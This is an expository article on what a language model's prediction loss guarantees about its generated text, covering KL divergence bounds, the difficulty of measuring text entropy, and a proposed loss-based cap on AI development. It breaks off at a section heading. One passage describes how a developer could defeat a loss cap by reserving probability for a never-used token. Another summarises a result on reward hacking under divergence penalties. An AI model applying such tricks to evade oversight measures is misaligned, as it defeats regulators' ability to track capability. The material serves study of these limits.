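# What Low Prediction Loss Guarantees About the Text a Language Model Generates

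## How a model trained to predict text comes to generate it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers start with a neural network and a very large corpus, and adjust the network until it predicts well, at each point in the corpus, what comes next. They grade the predictions with a score called log loss. People then use the trained network for a different task, generating text. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most current AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from this one training process, and he wants developers to compare their models by log loss. What a good log loss implies about the generated text is a question in probability theory.

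### One token at a time

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short pieces, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the text so far (the prefix), the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gives the example of "The food was", after which a model could put high probabilities on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland".

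These next-token probabilities fix the probability of any whole sequence, by multiplication. For three tokens,

Q(y₁ y₂ y₃) = Q(y₁) × Q(y₂ | y₁) × Q(y₃ | y₁ y₂),

where the bar means "given that this came before". A longer sequence just has more factors. Suppose that after "The food was" a model gives "bland" a probability of 0.05, then a full stop 0.4, then the end of the text 0.1. The text finishes in exactly this way with probability 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.002.

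A model needs a token that marks the end of a text, and it must make that token likely enough that generation stops with probability 1. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a coin whose first toss is fair. After heads it shows heads forever, and after tails it either shows tails again or stops. The endless run of heads has probability 0.5, so the probabilities of the finite sequences sum to only 0.5. The book also shows that they always sum to 1 when the network's internal encoding of the prefix stays within fixed bounds, as it does in most models in use.

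Every distribution over sequences can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, as Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) note in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*. But these probabilities can be hard to compute. For example, if the text consists of a large number followed by its prime factors, predicting the token after the number means factoring it.

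To generate text, a computer draws a token at random using the network's probabilities, appends it to the prefix, feeds the longer prefix back into the network and repeats until it draws the end token. The result is a rollout, and the number of tokens in it is the horizon, H. The computer draws y₁ with probability Q(y₁), then y₂ with probability Q(y₂ | y₁), and so on, so the probability of generating each sequence is the one given by the product formula. The resulting distribution over sequences is the model distribution, Q. This assumes sampling at temperature 1, which uses the network's probabilities unchanged. Many applications sharpen the probabilities first, which gives a different distribution.

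The source distribution, P, is the distribution over sequences from which the training text comes. P is an idealisation. Cotterell and colleagues assume that the texts in a corpus are independent draws from a single unknown distribution, and they add that developers break this assumption whenever they split long documents into separate training examples, apparently without much harm.

### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

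A model's loss on the next token of a real text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is 0.51 nats for a token with probability 0.6 and 4.6 nats for one with probability 0.01 (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average of this loss over text from the source. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the losses along a sequence add up to −ln Q(sequence), so minimising log loss on a corpus maximises the probability the model gives it. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the per-token loss, which can be read as the effective number of plausible next words. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lists a test perplexity of 23.7 for OpenAI's GPT-2, or a log loss of about 3.17 nats.

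No model can bring the loss to zero, because the source is partly random. For example, a source might continue "I would like some" with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, while a model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Next token | Source P | Model Q | Model's loss, −ln Q | Loss with the true probabilities, −ln P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tea | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.357 |
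| coffee | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 1.204 |
| average, weighted by P | | | 0.632 | 0.611 |

The model's loss on "coffee" is lower than the true probabilities would give, but its higher loss on "tea" outweighs this because "tea" comes up more often. The 0.611 nats in the last column is the entropy of the source, the average of −ln P, and no Q can have a lower average loss. The gap of 0.0216 nats is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, written KL(P‖Q), which is the average under P of ln(P/Q). Here that is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.1079 − 0.0863 = 0.0216.

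The split is general, and it takes one line. Since −ln Q = −ln P + ln(P/Q) for every outcome, averaging both sides under P gives

log loss = entropy of P + KL(P‖Q).

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It therefore measures the excess loss, the part that a better model could remove. Cotterell and colleagues explain it through data compression. An ideal code for the source would store a million of these drink orders in about 881,000 bits, while a code built from the model's probabilities would need about 912,000. The difference of 31,000 bits is the divergence over the million orders, expressed in bits. This is also why Pachocki treats "predictor" and "compressor" as synonyms.

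### From one token to a whole sequence

All of this applies equally well when an "outcome" is an entire document. The excess loss of a whole sequence, written D, is KL(P‖Q) with P and Q as distributions over sequences, and the chain rule for KL divergence connects it to the token-by-token losses that training measures. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) write out the proof in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*. Both P and Q are products of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per token:

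ln [P(y) / Q(y)] = Σₜ ln [P(yₜ | prefix) / Q(yₜ | prefix)].

Now average over sequences from P. The term for token t depends only on that token and its prefix, so everything after it averages out. Hold the prefix fixed and average over the token alone, and the term becomes the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that prefix. What remains is an average over prefixes:

D = Σₜ (average over prefixes from P) KL( P(· | prefix) ‖ Q(· | prefix) ).

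Suppose each order has a second token, either "hot" or "iced". After "tea", the source and the model both give each option probability 0.5. After "coffee", the source gives "hot" 0.9 and "iced" 0.1, while the model still gives each 0.5, a divergence of 0.368 nats. Since 30% of the source's sequences start with "coffee", D = 0.0216 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.368 = 0.132 nats per sequence, or 0.066 nats per token. The two figures differ by a factor of H, which is in the thousands for a long document, so a statement about "excess loss" is close to useless unless it specifies whether the loss is per sequence or per token.

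The same sum also bounds the excess loss on stretches of intermediate length. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers the next k tokens after a prefix from the source and adds up the excess loss of every such stretch in a text of n tokens. Each token falls into at most k stretches, so the total is at most k × D and the average per stretch is at most kD/n. With D = 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, the excess loss on a 50-token continuation of a genuine text averages at most half a nat.

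### Scoring given text and generating new text

The prefixes in the chain rule come from P. The same is true in training, where the model predicts each token from the tokens that actually came before it in the text, whatever it had thought likely. Practitioners call this teacher forcing. In generation, every prefix is the model's own output. In the example, "coffee" opens 30% of the source's texts but 40% of the rollouts, so the model more often has to continue from "coffee", where its next prediction is bad.

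The mismatch is starker at prefixes that the source never produces. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the true next-token probabilities uniquely minimise log loss on every prefix the source can produce, but this result doesn't cover other prefixes. Suppose no source text opens with "cocoa", while a model opens with it 1% of the time and divides the other 99% correctly. This raises the loss by −ln 0.99, about 0.010 nats. Whatever the model writes after "cocoa", whether a sensible order or noise, adds nothing more to the loss, because no scored text starts that way. Cotterell and colleagues describe the practical worry, known as exposure bias, that small errors can compound into degenerate text because training never includes the model's own mistakes.

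Log loss still constrains rollouts. The chain rule is an identity, and its left-hand side compares the source's distribution over complete sequences with the distribution of rollouts. If D is small, rollouts that open with "cocoa", or do anything else the source never does, must be rare. Pinsker's inequality quantifies this by using D to bound the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. The bound is weak when D is not small, and it does not limit what the rare rollouts contain.

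### Which way round the divergence runs

KL divergence is not symmetric. The forward divergence, KL(P‖Q), averages over text drawn from the source, while the reverse, KL(Q‖P), averages over text drawn from the model. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the chain rule for the reverse divergence, the prefixes come from the model's own rollouts. For the two-token drink orders, the forward divergence is 0.132 nats and the reverse is 0.227 nats.

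Pretraining cannot minimise the reverse divergence, although it seems the natural choice for someone who cares about generated text. Estimating it requires the probability that the source would assign to each sentence the model generates, which is unknown. A developer can estimate the forward divergence, up to the constant entropy of the source, using only samples from P, which a corpus provides. The reverse divergence becomes usable when a second model replaces the source, as in distillation, where a student model imitates a teacher whose probabilities a computer can evaluate.

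The forward direction is therefore the relevant one, and it penalizes the two kinds of error very differently. If an event happens 1% of the time under the source and the model gives it one chance in a million, the divergence from this alone is 0.082 nats. At one chance in a trillion it is 0.220 nats, and it grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero, where it is infinite. If the roles are swapped, so that the source produces the event once in a million and the model 1% of the time, the divergence is 0.010 nats, and it stays there however improbable the event is under the source. Cotterell and colleagues note that cross-entropy has no explicit penalty for covering too much, so gibberish keeps some probability. The penalty is indirect, because probabilities sum to one and whatever the model gives to gibberish it takes from real text. This penalty depends only on how much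 probability is misplaced, so a harmless typo and a dangerous instruction with the same probability under the model are penalized equally if the source never produces either.

Zucchet and Linderman offer evidence that trained models spread probability too widely. They prove that once training can no longer lower the loss by scaling the network's final layer up or down, the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions equals its log loss on the training data. The log loss is the source's entropy plus the excess loss, so the model's average entropy is higher than the source's by exactly that excess. In OLMo 2, a family of open models released with their training data, they found that entropy and log loss matched closely at every model size on the data each model had last trained on. An older family, Pythia, behaved the same way. They conclude that pretrained models tend to leak probability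 outside the range of the real data rather than to be overconfident about likely tokens. Their result supports the claim about overconfidence, at least on average. The claim about leakage goes slightly beyond what they measured, because a model can also be too spread out among tokens the source does use. If the source gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a model that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 is more spread out but puts no probability on any other token.

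### Pretrained and post-trained models

Everything so far concerns a pretrained or base model, which is trained only to minimise log loss on text. Most people use assistants, which are post-trained models: developers have trained a base model further on instructions, preferences or rewards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. A bound derived from pretraining loss therefore applies to the base model's rollouts, and extending it to an assistant requires a further argument about what post-training changed. In the OLMo 2 measurements, entropy no longer matched loss on the pretraining data after the model was fine-tuned on instructions.

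Base models are quickly getting better at prediction. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its base models, all scored on one fixed set of the company's own code. The log loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The entropy of the source is constant on a fixed test set, so any fall in loss is a fall in excess loss, and Q is getting closer to P, in the forward direction, on prefixes from P. The open question is what that closeness guarantees about a sampled sequence, whether it is a short answer or a long document, an everyday event or a rare one, and how much of the guarantee remains after someone selects among the samples or trains the model further.

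## What "near-optimal" means and whether it can be measured

Guarantees about generated text usually assume that D, the excess loss of a whole sequence, is small. This is one of at least three senses in which researchers call a language model near-optimal, and it is the one that nobody can verify for real text.

### Three meanings

"Near-optimal" can mean that a model is close to the source, so that KL(P‖Q) is small. It can also mean that the model's loss is close to the lowest that any model in some class reaches, such as networks of a given size. Or it can mean that the model is locally optimal, so that no change from a stated family of simple changes lowers its loss. Scaling the network's final layer up or down is one such family.

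An artificial source shows how far apart these are. Suppose every text consists of 100 random digits followed by the same 100 digits again. The second half adds no information, so the entropy is 100 × ln 10, or 230 nats per sequence. A model that gives every digit a probability of 1/10 at every position has a loss of 200 × ln 10, or 461 nats, so D is 230 nats.

This model is exactly optimal among models that see only the last ten tokens, because the last ten digits carry no information about the next one. But the second half of its rollouts matches the first with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while the two halves always match in the source. The model is not locally optimal if the family allows raising the probability of the digit that stood 100 places back, since even a small increase lowers the loss.

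With a different class and a different family, the same model is only locally optimal. If the class is networks with access to the whole text, some of them copy the first half and reach a loss near 230 nats, so the uniform model is far from the best. But if the family contains only changes that ignore the context, such as making the digit 7 more likely everywhere or sharpening every prediction by the same factor, none of them lowers the uniform model's loss.

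A third model guesses uniformly in the first half and then gives the correct digit a probability of 0.999 in the second. Its D is 100 × −ln 0.999 = 0.10 nats. It isn't strictly locally optimal, because sharpening the second half would help a little. Its loss also isn't close to that of the best short-memory model, because it is about 230 nats lower. Still, a small D implies approximate versions of both properties. No loss can fall below the entropy, so no other model, and no change to this one, can achieve a loss more than 0.10 nats lower. The other two properties do not imply a small D.

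Each sense of "near-optimal" gives a different guarantee. A small D limits how far the probability of any event in the rollouts can be from its probability under the source. Being near the best in a class guarantees only that no other model in that class would predict much better, which bears on the rollouts only if someone can also show that the class contains a model close to the source. Local optimality guarantees statistical regularities that depend on the family. For scaling the final layer, Zucchet and Linderman proved that average entropy equals log loss, and for other families the regularity is a form of calibration. The uniform digit model satisfies the equality exactly, with entropy and loss both at 2.303 nats per token, even though its excess loss is 230 nats.

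### Why the entropy of text is unknown

A model's log loss is easy to estimate by scoring the model on held-out text, which is text the developers kept out of training. The excess loss is the log loss minus the entropy of the source, and calculating that entropy requires P, which nobody can compute for human writing. A corpus contains draws from P, but almost every long text appears in it only once, and we can't tell from one appearance whether the text had a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ or 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

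A better statistical method would not fix this. Compare a source that produces 1,000 independent random digits with one that picks at random from a fixed list of a trillion randomly generated strings of the same length. The first has an entropy of 2,303 nats per sequence and the second only 27.6. A researcher who collects 10,000 texts from the second source has about a 0.005% chance of seeing any string twice, and without a repeat the sample looks the same as one from the first source. A model that gives every digit a probability of 1/10 has a loss of 2,303 nats on both. Its excess loss is zero for the first source and 2,275 nats for the second, and the researcher cannot determine from the sample which applies.

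The entropy of a sequence of tokens is never negative, so a model's excess loss is at most its log loss. For real text this bound is surely far too high, since some of what people write is unpredictable, but nobody knows how much. One could also fit a curve to the losses of successive models and take the level where it seems to flatten out. That level estimates what models of this kind could reach with this kind of training, so it is again a measure of near-optimality within a class.

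### A lower bound from a better model

A test in the other direction is available. Suppose a developer scores an older model, A, and a newer one, B, on the same held-out text. Each loss is the entropy plus that model's own excess, so the entropy cancels in the difference:

loss(A) − loss(B) = KL(P‖A) − KL(P‖B) ≤ KL(P‖A).

The last step holds because B's excess cannot be negative, so the older model's excess is at least its loss minus the newer model's loss. In the drink-order example, the model's loss on the first token was 0.632 nats. If a newer model had a loss of 0.615 nats, the older model's excess would have to be at least 0.017 nats. The true value was 0.0216 nats.

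This test can show that a model was far from the source, but not that a model is close to it. It provides no information about the best existing model until someone builds a better one.

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 make the calculation possible for some well-known systems. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Log-perplexity is the per-token log loss, measured in nats if OpenAI's chart uses natural logarithms, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). OpenAI also expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.7, so the last column of the table shows what a loss of 0.70 would imply.

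| Model | Log loss, nats per token | Excess over 1,000 tokens is at least | The same, if a later model reaches 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 230 nats | 290 nats |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 150 nats | 210 nats |
| Later model | 0.76 | no bound | 60 nats |

GPT-4's excess on this code was therefore somewhere between 0.15 and 0.91 nats per token. Even a gap of 0.15 means that the later model gives the correct token a probability about 16% higher on (geometric) average, which compounds over 1,000 tokens to a factor of e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound when D is this large. Claims about GPT-4's long rollouts therefore can't be based on GPT-4 having been close to this source.

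### How far to trust the 150 nats

The calculation is valid only if both models predict the same units. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the bound is probably too weak, because o200k has a larger vocabulary, which tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on this code, for example, 0.76 nats per new token would equal 0.72 per old token, and the gap to GPT-4 would grow from 0.15 to 0.19. If it produced more tokens on this code, the gap would shrink.

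The newer model must also not have trained on the test text. A model that has memorised a file can predict it with almost no loss, far below the entropy, and then the inequality fails. OpenAI held the files out, but they come from its own codebase, where code is often copied between files, and a near-duplicate in the training data would have some of the same effect. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out text is also small. The small sample matters less for the difference between two models' losses than for either loss alone, because both models are tested on the same easy and hard passages.

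A bigger limitation is that P here is OpenAI's code, which is not the source GPT-4 learned from. If the files rely on libraries or house conventions that appeared after GPT-4's training, its loss will be higher as a result. This is still excess loss on P, but part of it comes from the change of source rather than a poor fit to the old one. So the 150 nats do not carry over to, for example, ordinary English prose from 2021.

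One critic of OpenAI's chart objected that recent models train with more focus on code, so results on code exaggerate their progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using only data from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, though the correlation was sometimes weaker on individual datasets. OpenAI's models may differ from these 19.

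### The fall in loss during 2026

A plateau in loss does not necessarily mean that prediction is approaching the entropy of the text. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and the improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. Judging by the 0.76 model, the models on that plateau could still have improved by something like 0.15 nats per token on this test set.

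Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, in an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, date the acceleration to February 2026. They fitted two straight lines, meeting at that point, to the losses of OpenAI's released models, and left out an internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first, so an improvement of 0.15 nats that would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier pace takes about one at the later pace. The factor depends on how one fits the trend. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

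The bend in METR's plot may have a mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of ordinary progress in a few months with a lot of unused computing power to draw on. The bend coincides with a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely right, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and thinks METR should have included it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which *Don't Worry About the Vase* considers possible but doubtful.

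Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, 2026, fits gw's account fairly well. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was relatively flat and Anthropic's kept falling. If OpenAI was partly catching up, its curve should bend more sharply than a competitor's. Subtracting one curve from the other doesn't bound either company's excess, because the inequality requires losses measured on text from a single source and the two companies used different test sets.

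Measures of what the finished models can do show no matching break. METR looked at two: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score, and its own METR Capability Index. Techkoll reports that METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest in a December 5 note that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model can write out pages of reasoning before it answers, and getting better at this raises benchmark scores even if the base model's loss hardly changes. They present this as a hypothesis. It agrees with an OpenAI remark, listed by overfeed.news, that this written-out reasoning, called chain-of-thought, does not reduce a model's perplexity.

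### Loss as a limit on AI development

OpenAI made these losses public because it wants to use loss to regulate the pace of AI development. Pachocki argues that tracking progress in training better predictors is key to understanding how AI advances, and that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stands. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The argument for using loss is that it has tracked ability well so far. Raschka finds it fascinating how well next-token loss still correlates with perceived real-world performance, and OpenAI links specific losses to specific abilities, such as 0.76 to the mathematical results.

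The proposal requires a stable relation between loss and capability, but it doesn't require knowing the entropy of text. A limit of, say, 0.70 nats on a fixed test set applies to the loss itself, and two models scored on the same files can be compared however far both are from the optimum.

Kaplan shares the aim, which for him is to keep AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and he values loss as a research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he objects to using it as a limit. Large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, greatly raised scores on measures such as ECI but left loss almost unchanged, so he thinks loss fails to measure much of what makes models capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly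 the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports that Anthropic sees two problems with a cap on pretraining. Companies would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, although it has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a cap would leave untouched, using the same 19 open-weight models. All of them were trained to reason before answering, and they were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear function that predicts a model's ECI score from the log-perplexity of its base model, adjusted to be independent of the tokenizer, and the release date of the post-trained version. The function fits the scores closely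 (R² = 0.90). Its coefficient on the date estimates how fast capability rises among models whose base models predict equally well, which is 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so the estimated share of progress that a cap would leave untouched is 6.9 divided by 13.3, or 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%).

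If that ratio held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks it is far from certain that it would hold, and the interval doesn't cover that uncertainty. The 19 models come from a period without a cap. With a cap, post-training and longer reasoning would be the only ways left to make progress, and companies would presumably put more effort into them, so the 52% could well be too low. The release-date effect in the regression also includes any improvement over those 18 months that didn't change perplexity, whether or not it came from post-training. Dropping some of the models, such as all but those from one company, sometimes changed the estimate a lot, but 52% stayed within the error bars each time.

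Developers could also cheat, which Ivanov mentions but does not analyse. Ivanov imagines a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite without limiting how capable it can be. More subtly, a developer could train a model to reserve 10% of its probability at every step for a token that no real text contains, which raises the measured loss by −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats per token. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then score about 0.87, most of the way back to GPT-4's loss. If the developer blocks that token during generation and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, the generated text has exactly the distribution it would have had without the trick.

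## What a small whole-sequence excess guarantees

If D is small, any property of a complete text occurs in nearly the same fraction of the model's rollouts as of source texts, and D alone determines how close the two fractions must be. This holds even for properties nobody had in mind during training, and even though the model builds each rollout on its own earlier output.

### The largest gap over all events

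An event E is any set of complete sequences, such as all texts with a spelling mistake or all programs that pass a certain test. It has probability P(E) under the source and Q(E) under the model. The total variation distance is the largest gap between P(E) and Q(E) over all events.

The worst event consists of every sequence that the model makes more likely than the source does, so it is easy to find when both distributions are known. In the drink-order example, the source gives hot tea and iced tea 0.35 each, hot coffee 0.27 and iced coffee 0.03. The model gives the two teas 0.30 each and the two coffees 0.20 each. Only iced coffee is more likely under the model than under the source, so the total variation distance is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. The model gives the other three orders 0.17 less in total than the source does.

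Nobody can list the probabilities of real documents like this, so the gap has to come from the loss. Pinsker's inequality provides it:

total variation distance ≤ √(D/2).

For the drink orders, D was 0.132 nats, so no event's probability can differ by more than 0.257. The largest actual difference was 0.17.

### Why the loss limits the gap

The proof has two steps. The first discards everything about a text except whether it belongs to E. The chain rule for KL divergence works for any way of revealing a text in stages, so one can first reveal whether the text is in E and then reveal which text it is. D is the sum of the divergences from the two stages, and the second cannot be negative. Therefore

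kl(P(E), Q(E)) ≤ D,

where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that processing data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart.

The second step is to bound how different two coins can be if their divergence is at most D. For fixed q, the divergence is zero at p = q, its slope in p is also zero there, and its second derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is never below 4. The divergence is therefore at least 2(p − q)². Since it is also at most D, |p − q| ≤ √(D/2), which is Pinsker's inequality. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses the same reduction to coins and the same second derivative to prove sharper versions.

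### The model's own prefixes

The proof compares two distributions over complete sequences, one of which is the distribution rollouts are drawn from, so it doesn't use prefixes. In the "cocoa" example, nothing the model writes after the bad opening adds to its loss, but this affects only the 1% of rollouts with that opening.

Researchers in imitation learning, where an imitator learns to predict a demonstrator's actions, long treated this problem as more serious. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) describe the standard analysis, which measures the rate of wrong actions on the demonstrator's data and assumes the worst after each one. The possible loss of reward therefore grows with the horizon as well as the error rate. They instead compare whole trajectories. For a demonstrator that always acts the same way in the same situation, they use the probability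 that the two policies disagree at least once during a run. This probability is the same whichever policy is in control, because both take the same actions in a run without disagreement. An estimate from the demonstrator's runs therefore also applies to the imitator's runs.

Foster and colleagues also show that training with log loss is maximum likelihood over whole trajectories, so the usual training method already has the right objective. Their guarantee that training succeeds assumes that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, but a small trajectory-level error implies good rollouts even without that assumption.

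### A sharper bound for a single event

Pinsker's inequality gives the same limit for every event on how far the model's frequency can be from the source's. The coin bound is more informative when the event's frequency in the source is known. Iced coffee makes up 3% of the source's orders. With D = 0.132, it can make up at most 20.2% of the model's orders by the coin bound, compared with 28.7% by Pinsker's inequality. The model's actual figure is 20%, which is close to the coin bound because nearly all of the model's excess loss comes from iced coffee.

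The limits have no simple formula, but a computer can solve for them numerically. The last column of the table lists them for an event that occurs in 10% of source texts.

| D, nats per sequence | Largest gap, Pinsker | Largest gap, Bretagnolle–Huber | Possible frequency in rollouts of an event at 10% in the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 9.4% to 10.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 5.1% to 17.0% |
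| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.03% to 57.5% |
| 10 | no limit (2.24) | 0.99998 | almost 0 to 99.999% |

The ranges in the last column are the narrowest that can be derived from D alone. For any frequency in a range, one can build a model with that frequency by multiplying the source's probabilities by one factor inside the event and another outside it.

The model's frequency is often the easy one to measure, since anyone with access can draw more samples. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined form of Pinsker's inequality for this case. If the model produces the event more often than the source does, the gap is at most √(2D × Q(E)). Suppose 5% of rollouts contain a certain error and D is 0.001. Then the gap is at most 0.01, so at least 4% of source texts contain the error too, and the source accounts for most of the model's error rate.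 The standard Pinsker inequality would guarantee only 2.8%.

### When the excess is large

Once D reaches 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality permits a gap of 1, which is no restriction at all. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality,

total variation distance ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)),

stays below 1 for every finite D. *On f-Divergences* (2018) puts the crossover at 1.594 nats: Pinsker's inequality is tighter below this and Bretagnolle–Huber above it.

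The second inequality is rarely useful in practice, though. An excess of just 0.01 nats per token gives D = 10 for a 1,000-token text, and the inequality then limits the gap only to 0.99998. If every source text closes its brackets, the coin bound at D = 10 guarantees only that about one rollout in 22,000 does so.

The guarantee is stronger for short stretches of text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* considers yes-or-no tests applied to a real prefix and the k tokens that follow it. Averaged over all positions in a text of n tokens, the gap between a test's "yes" rates on the model's continuations and on the real ones is at most √(kD/2n). With D = 10 and n = 1,000, this is 0.16 for 5 tokens and 0.5 for 50. So even when there is no useful guarantee about whole documents, there can be one about the next phrase after a real prefix.

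The same paper has a second result that doesn't require a small D, which matters because nobody can verify D for real text. If a test of this kind finds a gap of α, one can improve the model by taking a suitable set of non-overlapping k-token blocks, multiplying the probability of those the test flags by e^(−α), and then rescaling. This lowers the log loss by at least α²/(4k) per token, which is 0.00005 nats for a gap of 0.1 over 50 tokens. So if no somewhat larger network could lower the loss by that much, no test small enough to be built into such a network can find a gap of 0.1, whether or not the developer knows what the test is.

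The theorem is about recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a working memory, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each network size. It also allows the network's running time to grow faster than exponentially in k. I would therefore treat it as an explanation of why lowering the loss tends to remove detectable flaws rather than as a guarantee about any existing model.

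### Error rates, pass rates and rewards

Many things people want to know about a model are rates, such as how often it misspells a word, writes code that fails to compile, or answers in the wrong language. With D = 0.02, each of these rates is within 10 percentage points of the source's rate. If 70% of the programs in the source pass their tests, between 60% and 79% of the model's programs do. The guarantee concerns resemblance to the source rather than quality, so a model that matches its source perfectly reproduces the source's bugs at the same rate.

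Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that the coin bound also holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1. They turn the score into an event by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and checking whether it falls below the score. A text with a score of 0.8 passes this check 80% of the time, so the overall pass rate equals the average score, and the bound for events applies.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) show in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the total variation distance is exactly the largest possible difference in expected reward between source and model, over all ways of rewarding complete sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. This maximum grows in proportion to the width of the scale. If readers rate texts from 0 to 10 and D is 0.02, the model's average rating is within one point of the source's.

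### Costs without a ceiling

The guarantee weakens as the scale of possible damage widens. Suppose an action does 1,000,000 units of damage, and its probability of appearing is 0.001 higher in rollouts than in source texts. The expected damage per rollout is then higher by 1,000. If the source never takes this action, the extra probability adds only about 0.001 nats to D. If the action did ten times as much damage, the expected damage from it would also be ten times as large, but D would not change. So without a ceiling on damage, no positive value of D limits the expected damage. Even with a ceiling of 1,000,000, Pinsker's inequality guarantees a difference of at most 1,000 only if D is at most 0.000002 nats.

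A related result concerns the divergence in the other direction. Developers who train a model on rewards often penalise its divergence from the starting model, averaged over the new model's outputs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the new model can have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence if rewards under the starting model are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. If the rewards are light-tailed, a small divergence keeps the average reward close to the starting model's.

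Light tails give no such protection in the direction that pretraining uses. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that behaves like the open model Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and outputs one extremely improbable string the other 1%. The policy's divergence from Llama 2-chat is 13.35 nats, because their measure increases as the string becomes less probable under Llama 2-chat. But if Llama 2-chat is the source and the policy is the model, D is only −ln 0.99, or 0.010 nats, and an even less probable string would not increase it.

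### Prompts and sampling

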